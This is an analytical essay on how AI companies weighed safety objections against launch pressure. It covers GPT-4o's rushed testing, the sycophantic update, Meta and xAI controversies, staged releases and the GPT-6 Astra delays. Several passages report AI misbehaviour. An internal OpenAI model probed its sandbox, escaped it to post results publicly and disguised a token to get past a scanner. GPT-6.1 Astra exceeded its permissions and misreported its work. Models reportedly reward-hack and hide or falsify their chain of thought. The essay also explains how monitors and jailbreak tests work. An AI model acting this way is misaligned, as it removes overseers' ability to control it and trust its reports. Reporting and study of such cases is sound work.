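OpenAI launched another model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, and leaders had set the date before the safety team had the finished model. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal, staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. Three unnamed people described the pressure, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

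A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and concluded, "Let's not do it again." In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed, booked evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work.

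The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because OpenAI could have changed the product after a bad result and still held the event. It also shows how much the date mattered to the leaders, who had arranged to launch something whatever the tests found. In August 2024, OpenAI published results that rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release. The employees had expected the model to pass, but objected to how the company treated the tests.

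Later, more serious complaints about GPT-4o concerned a risk those tests did not cover. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, claiming that the company had rushed out a model that encouraged his dependence on it. OpenAI denies responsibility. An extra month of testing might have exposed such a risk, but probably not if the tests covered only help with biological weapons.

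On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against launching. It launched because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

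OpenAI explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when it could not measure them well. OpenAI's account does not identify who made the decision or show that Altman knew of the testers' doubts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* places the update in a wider pattern, citing a Financial Times report from two weeks earlier that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

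Companies sometimes shelve a feature that leaders wanted and staff opposed. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December, but OpenAI postponed this "adult mode". The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed a senior product policy executive who opposed it. OpenAI cited alleged discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to concerns she had raised. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company was also cutting other side projects, so her arguments may not have been the reason.

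### Meta's companions and xAI's image tools

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's companion chatbots, which play characters that users can befriend, would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Unnamed employees said that staff had raised concerns and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pushed to loosen the bots' limits because he did not want to miss another trend after missing Snapchat and TikTok. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. It called the newspaper's tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but it did restrict sexual role-play for minors' accounts.

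Internal documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which Reuters reported on in January 2026, are stronger evidence. In 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively and pointed out that the same records show Zuckerberg saying explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. The documents suggest that he wanted to limit explicit content but impose fewer restrictions than his safety staff proposed. Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 while it built a new version.

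At the end of December 2025, users of X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026, and several days later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

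Musk, who runs xAI, joked about the images at first and later said he knew of no naked pictures of minors made by Grok. CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that before the scandal he had complained in a meeting about restrictions on the image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team left around that time. The Washington Post later reported that safety staff had warned managers that the company's tools could produce illegal images. These reports don't establish that Musk heard and rejected a specific warning about photo editing. A lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material* (2026) alleges that xAI trained Grok on confirmed abuse material, but that claim concerns how the company built the model.

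At the OpenAI trial four months after the scandal, Musk presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, as *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts. His answer suggests that such documents had little influence on his decisions, though he could care about safety without knowing the term.

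The evidence about the five chief executives is therefore uneven:

| Chief executive | What the evidence supports | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | He wanted OpenAI's models in products quickly | Recording of a subordinate |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | He led the company during the rush; no public evidence that he saw the risk evaluation | Press reports |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He gave a colleague a false account of a legal clearance; his part in the GPT-4o decisions is unclear | Colleague's sworn testimony |
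| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | He favoured fewer restrictions than safety staff did | Staff messages filed in court |
| Elon Musk, xAI | He disliked limits on the image generator | One unnamed source |

### How objections lost their force

Leaders rarely needed to overrule an objector directly. In India, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the people who might have said no learned of the release too late. Telling reviewers too late is the hardest practice to detect because it leaves no written objection. Requiring reviewers to sign off on a release would help more than giving them stronger powers once they are consulted.

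A fixed launch date, by contrast, limits testing to the time left. In the earlier example of a limited stage, a test that caught four dangers in five left an average loss of 12. If a shortened test catches only two in five, the average loss rises to 36, so shortening it makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than 24. Nobody is known to have made such a comparison before choosing GPT-4o's launch date. The fallback plan reduced the problem, but it would work only if a week of tests found whatever was wrong.

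Calling a product an experiment can lower the standard it has to meet. The label was partly accurate for Bard and Bing, since both companies began with waiting lists and warned users about errors. But at Google, the label also meant that reviewers could no longer recommend against launching. An experiment should have a stated question, a limited number of subjects and a result that would end it. Neither Google nor Microsoft told the public what result would have made it withdraw its chatbot.

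Google also considered lowering its pass marks for launch. Bloomberg reported that Gennai told colleagues a product might need only 80% or 85% on fairness, though it would still need 100% on child safety. Lower marks are defensible if leaders set them before seeing the scores. If leaders lower a mark because a rival has launched, whether a product passes depends as much on the company's impatience as on the product's quality.

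Favourable user ratings were especially misleading in the sycophancy case because users tend to enjoy flattery, so the more the model flattered them, the stronger the case for release appeared. A trial with more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model was too sycophantic. Like the engineers before the Challenger launch, the expert testers could not quantify their worry.

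Removing people who object to a release has little effect on that release but more on later ones. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. According to the Piedmont Exedra, the company offered the members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none in which she could continue the work, and left. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and the timing alone cannot prove retaliation. Who does the work afterwards still matters, because a company that breaks up a team without reassigning its research will hear fewer objections, whatever its motive.

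### The case for the leaders

The leaders can fairly reply that these releases did less damage than their critics feared. The Bing chatbot's erratic replies embarrassed Microsoft more than they hurt anyone, and GPT-4o passed the tests that staff had rushed through. Millions of people found the chatbots useful despite their mistakes, and waiting would have delayed those benefits. The cases are also a biased sample, because reporters mostly hear about objections that someone was upset enough to leak.

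They also argue that use reveals faults that tests miss. The sycophantic update supports this to some extent. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong but did not identify it, while the public recognised the flattery within days. OpenAI could then withdraw the update for everyone at once, and it learned something about training on user ratings that it might not have learned from months of internal discussion. A company that refused to launch until every tester felt comfortable would release very little, and users would still find faults that its testers had missed.

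This defence works when harm is small, shows itself quickly and stops when the company withdraws the product. The harm from Grok's image tools doesn't stop then, because the people in the pictures cannot take them back. xAI also had little to learn from releasing them, since people had used other software to undress others in photographs for years. With companion chatbots, any harm to a teenager may build up slowly in private conversations, so wide use could continue for a long time before anyone noticed the harm.

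Learning through release also requires leaders to choose a release small enough that mistakes do little harm, and to act on what they learn. Microsoft's test in India could have been a model. It was limited, ran months before the main launch, and drew complaints about the same behaviour that later made headlines.

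## AI models held back or released in stages

In 2019, three years before Microsoft's test in India, OpenAI tried a more deliberate staged release with GPT-2. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were staging the release of models that could break into well-defended computers.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 could continue any text a user gave it well enough to produce plausible news reports about events that never happened. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November.

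OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and presented the delay partly as practice for more dangerous models. Nobody outside the company had asked it to wait. Two of the people behind the announcement, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

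Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let outside research groups study the larger versions of GPT-2. It published the findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last step added little credibility. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

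Some researchers called the warnings a publicity stunt. Others complained that they could not check OpenAI's claims or study the model's flaws without the weights. The delay was also easy to get around. In August 2019 two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The lack of misuse could mean that caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The copy makes the second explanation more likely, because anyone could have used it for more than two months before OpenAI published the original, and no wave of fake news followed. However, OpenAI could have missed some misuse because it couldn't see what people did with the weights they downloaded. Waiting nine months cost the company little because it had no product to sell.

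### Two delays before 2026

Anthropic probably gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude that spring but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company feared starting a race, and that waiting was commercially expensive and probably gave away the lead in consumer AI.

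Nobody can check that estimate. ChatGPT had the backing of Microsoft's money and computers, while Anthropic was a little over a year old, so an earlier Claude might have had a much smaller effect. Holding Claude back also delayed the race Anthropic feared by only a few months, because the release of ChatGPT started it anyway. Still, the decision is a rare example of leaders holding back a product when they had no rival product to respond to and no rule required them to wait.

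Altman announced a shorter delay at OpenAI on 11 July 2025. The company had planned to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 the following week, but he said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the model, in two sizes, on 5 August.

With the release, OpenAI published the results of a test in which its staff had fine-tuned the larger model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Even this version did not reach the High threshold. The test suits open weights because anyone who downloads them can try the same fine-tuning. Outside experts reviewed the method and other researchers could examine the model, but neither group could tell whether the extra 25 days had changed anything. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model on the day of Altman's announcement,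 which may have given OpenAI another reason to want more time.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. According to the company, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

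Anthropic gave about a dozen partners access to the model through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use it. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Defenders got the model first because they need more time. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as he finds it, but a defender has to write a fix and get everyone to install it. If both had received the model on the same day, attackers would have been ahead until the fixes were in place. Giving it to a few dozen organisations could protect a very large number of people, because those organisations maintain software that almost everyone uses. But it did not directly help smaller software projects outside the programme. Commey's model of early access also shows that a head start helps only those who use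 it quickly.

Anthropic could not publish the details of flaws that nobody had repaired yet, so outsiders could not see its best evidence. It did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some secret reports so that it could later prove it had held them. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, though nobody was actively defending the network. This gave outsiders much better confirmation than they had for GPT-2 in February 2019. Some critics again suspected marketing, and a company can benefit from saying its product is too powerful to sell, but the institute had nothing to gain from agreeing.

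Access widened mainly through added safeguards. The two successors Anthropic introduced in June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were divided between general and vetted customers in the same way as the November versions, although a government directive soon interrupted both. Most customers therefore got a model that refuses the most dangerous requests, rather than the one the first defenders had used.

### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

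On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff had to stop any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and automated monitors would check all use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

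Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI still intended to release Astra.

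After security incidents in July, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, including some training for Astra. It disclosed this only on 18 August, when its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

During these weeks, OpenAI built a new system for monitoring its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are supposed to stop the activity if they cannot. This rule makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain, unlike the decision on the night before the Challenger launch to go ahead despite uncertainty.

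The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. OpenAI also said the security work as a whole had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum.

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen that material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

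OpenAI needed to show that its safeguards worked against two dangers, criminals using Astra and Astra acting without permission. To test the first, it sent Astra requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of them, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would clearly not be enough, and OpenAI also filters requests and watches risky accounts.

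To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI set up decoys that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model that recognised the decoys as a test might also behave better than it would elsewhere. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability in other settings.

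OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first so they could fix their security weaknesses, and compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It expected the safeguards in the ordinary version to interrupt some legitimate work.

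OpenAI's tests and rules seem to have prompted the delay, and there is no public sign that Altman resisted it. But *Path to Astra* does not disclose what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisers wanted more time than they got. Once the company had decided, its leaders promoted the model enthusiastically. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap".

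Twenty-seven days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI's statements do not include the launch date it had originally planned, so the length of the delay is unclear. The case shows that a company can satisfy a rule about critical danger within a month if it also judges when the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may have judged correctly, but it also had the most to gain from the launch.

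### GPT-6.1 Astra and the two failings

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within the scope and permissions it had been given and fell short in how it told users about its work.

The failings are worse when they occur together. A user who gets an honest report can discover that an agent has gone too far and repair the damage, but one who gets a misleading report may never check.

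Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, an improvement customers would have noticed at once. After the sycophantic update of 2025, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise here.

The decision applied to one version. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and in November it offered GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers.

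In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to staff doubts stopping a launch, but it is unclear whether anyone senior wanted to go ahead. The Wall Street Journal broke the story a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. That was a convenient time for OpenAI to look responsible, though it may not have chosen the timing.

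News reports differed on what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while CBS News called it a choice not to release the model. Jain's statement did not say what score would be good enough or when the company would try again. Outsiders could not test the claim because they did not have the model. In general, the more completely a company withholds a model, the harder it is for anyone else to learn whether it had good reason to.

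### Delays in training

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, a step beyond holding back a release. It described the pause in an essay published on 30 November and credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and complained that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

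Anthropic announced its own delay on the same day. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

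He called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. But a company with better security and more reliable training might lose less time to problems afterwards, so it may finish less than six weeks late, or not late at all.

Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when a model looks wrong. He also claimed that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agreed that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. But he added that at other times it does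 not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

| Case | Who began the restraint | What leaders did | Known cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's research and policy staff | Supported it | Nine months, little income | The model itself, once released |
| Claude, 2022 | Anthropic's leaders | Led it | Perhaps the lead in consumer AI | Almost nothing |
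| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI; Altman announced it | Backed it publicly | 25 days | The test method and the weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Led it | About two months of general sales | A government test; flaws once repaired |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Internal tests and written rules | Accepted delay, then promoted the model | Several weeks, extra computing, slower research | Published test results |
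| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Accepted it, as far as anyone knows | Not disclosed | A short statement |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | Led it | At least six weeks | The company's own account |

The public record of these cases does not show advisers stopping any release that their chief executive wanted. Leaders either proposed the restraint or went along with it. Advisers may sometimes win such arguments, but a company has little reason to publicise one that its chief executive lost. These cases, unlike the stand that FDA staff took over the Covid-19 vaccine, therefore provide little evidence of what happens when a safety team and a determined leader disagree.

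### What staff asked for, and what they feared

Employees of the leading companies made a joint appeal on 28 July 2026 in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list taken that day shows that 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed (Fortune, 2026).

In an open letter quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of frontier AI labs asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to withhold a model or stop training. They argued that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

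Some company leaders supported the appeal. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, among the signatories. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

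Executives' support made it easier for staff to sign, and probably made the letter milder. Fewer executives would have signed a demand that OpenAI delay a particular product. Nearly a quarter of the signatories hid their names, even though some of the most powerful people in the industry had given theirs. They may just have wanted privacy, but some may have thought that publicly calling for caution could hurt their careers.

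Four months later, on 24 November, Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying privately that they no longer believed their companies could safely release some of the unreleased models. Her sources said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

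The sources gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning their reward by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought to catch such behaviour, but the most advanced internal models reportedly sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version for the people watching. If so, the monitoring that OpenAI built for Astra would become less reliable as models improved, although detectors that inspect a model's internal activity might still work.

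Employees with direct knowledge told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited its pre-training delay.

Neither company denied that its staff were worried. Both replies describe what the company is prepared to do but do not address whether executives understand the danger. Anthropic's is more definite, because a six-week delay demands more of a company than a promise does. The staff fear what might happen in the future, and Mills does not report any executive releasing one of these models over their objections.

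Her sources remain anonymous, which makes their claims hard to weigh, but some colleagues have expressed similar concerns under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly shared a warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. He was quoting *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) himself wrote that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Staff and leaders therefore seem to disagree less about whether the danger exists than about whether leaders will act on it when a launch is at stake.

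### What a withheld model can still do

Some of the people Mills spoke to would keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell products based on them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an experience that shows how much risk that would leave.

The company had built a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and had let a limited number of staff use it. In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions, spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, and got out to post its work.

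Staff quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by Anthropic. The result was harmless and even useful, but an unreleased model had made public something that nobody at OpenAI had decided to release. OpenAI could not take it back, and a rival's model had built on it.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. Its output explicitly gave the purpose as getting past the scanner. A safeguard that checked actions one at a time might have allowed each step.

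OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the model's work from start to finish and can interrupt it. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. The company restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

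OpenAI argues that this supports releasing models in small steps, because no fixed set of tests would have predicted these failures. That seems right, and it was better to find them during limited internal use than after a public launch. But the model could already reach the outside world while staff were learning from it. Monitoring remained incomplete even after the new safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and major training runs, and had not applied it to every use of a model with tools.

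Companies may also keep models internal for reasons unrelated to caution. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of leading AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve advanced coding and research systems increasingly for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly deploy models that can speed up AI research, half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public deployment and the rest thought it would depend.

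Twelve interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason to hold a model back, and ten mentioned limited computing power, which a company can use for its own research or for customers but not both. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Only six mentioned security or the danger of the abilities spreading. But ten thought that the need for investment and revenue would push companies to release.

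The sample is small and selective, drawn from 182 invited researchers, and Field and colleagues used an AI model to help classify the answers. The interviews also predate the events of 2026. Even so, they suggest that withholding a model does not prove restraint, because a company's safety staff and its most competitive executives could support the same decision for opposite reasons.

One interviewee called internal-only deployment a major risk because outsiders would have less information. In November, Amodei proposed letting regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, and requiring companies to assess the risks before either begins. That would cover the period in which OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox, some time before a decision about public release.

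## How outside pressure differs from pressure within the chain of command

A regulator of the kind Amodei proposed in November would come under pressure from the companies it could stop. Frances Kelsey faced this kind of pressure in 1960, soon after she joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when a manufacturer wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States.

### Thalidomide, 1960 to 1961

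The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, received the application as an easy first assignment. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA intervened, so an official who did nothing was in effect approving the drug. The FDA could stop the 60-day period by telling the company that its application was incomplete. When the company sent more material, a new 60-day period began.

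Kelsey did this repeatedly and never had to reject the drug outright. She and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, thought Merrell's long-term safety studies were weak and many of its clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to evidence. Merrell had hoped to launch in March 1961. It contacted the agency about 50 times by letter, by phone and in person, and Kelsey later recalled that its representatives also complained about her to her superiors.

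In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. Merrell had not mentioned the problem in its application. In May she wrote to the company that it seemed to have known about the damage without frankly disclosing it. A Merrell representative complained to Ralph Smith, her superior, that the letter was somewhat libellous, but Smith supported her. That month she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had studied how a drug affected rabbit foetuses, and she knew that a foetus might not cope with a substance that adults tolerated.

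In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany. Merrell gave up its American application the following March. Estimates put the number of children harmed worldwide at more than 10,000.

Kelsey had not predicted the limb defects, and for much of the review she relied on other objections. Delay also did patients little harm, because doctors had other sedatives. Some American women took the drug while pregnant despite her decision, because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called investigation, which the law then allowed without approval.

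Merrell had no authority over Kelsey, so it went to her superiors. If Smith, her boss, had told her to hurry, she would have faced an instruction rather than a drug company's request. His refusal to pass on the pressure helped her keep asking questions as much as the law did.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about the conditions on which a customer could use Anthropic's models, not about a first release. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

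In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or switch the model off once the military had it.

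On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed a company that the first would exclude as too dangerous to use.

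Amodei refused two days later, though he did not reject military work in general. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) began by affirming the importance of using AI to defend democracies. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he pointed out was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fortune, 2026).

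If the department did not want to do these things, it was objecting to letting a supplier forbid them. Common Dreams quotes Parnell saying that no company would "dictate the terms" of operational decisions. That is a reasonable position for an elected government, particularly in a borderline case when troops are waiting for an answer. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception. Anthropic later said it had never believed that a private company should take part in operational decisions.

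On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The company received the formal designation on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

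Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, had denied the company a hearing beforehand and had gone beyond the first statute. She accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked, but found that it had acted unlawfully by trying to cripple Anthropic for disagreeing in public.

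In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused Anthropic emergency relief on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against judicial interference in an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

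Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of sabotage, which involves concealment. The majority worried that a company able to train limits into a model might add one that the military had not agreed to.

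The two rulings are compatible, since Lin examined the government's motive and the appeals court held that the designation did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government only had to win once to create risks for contractors who rely on Claude. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, though the September ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

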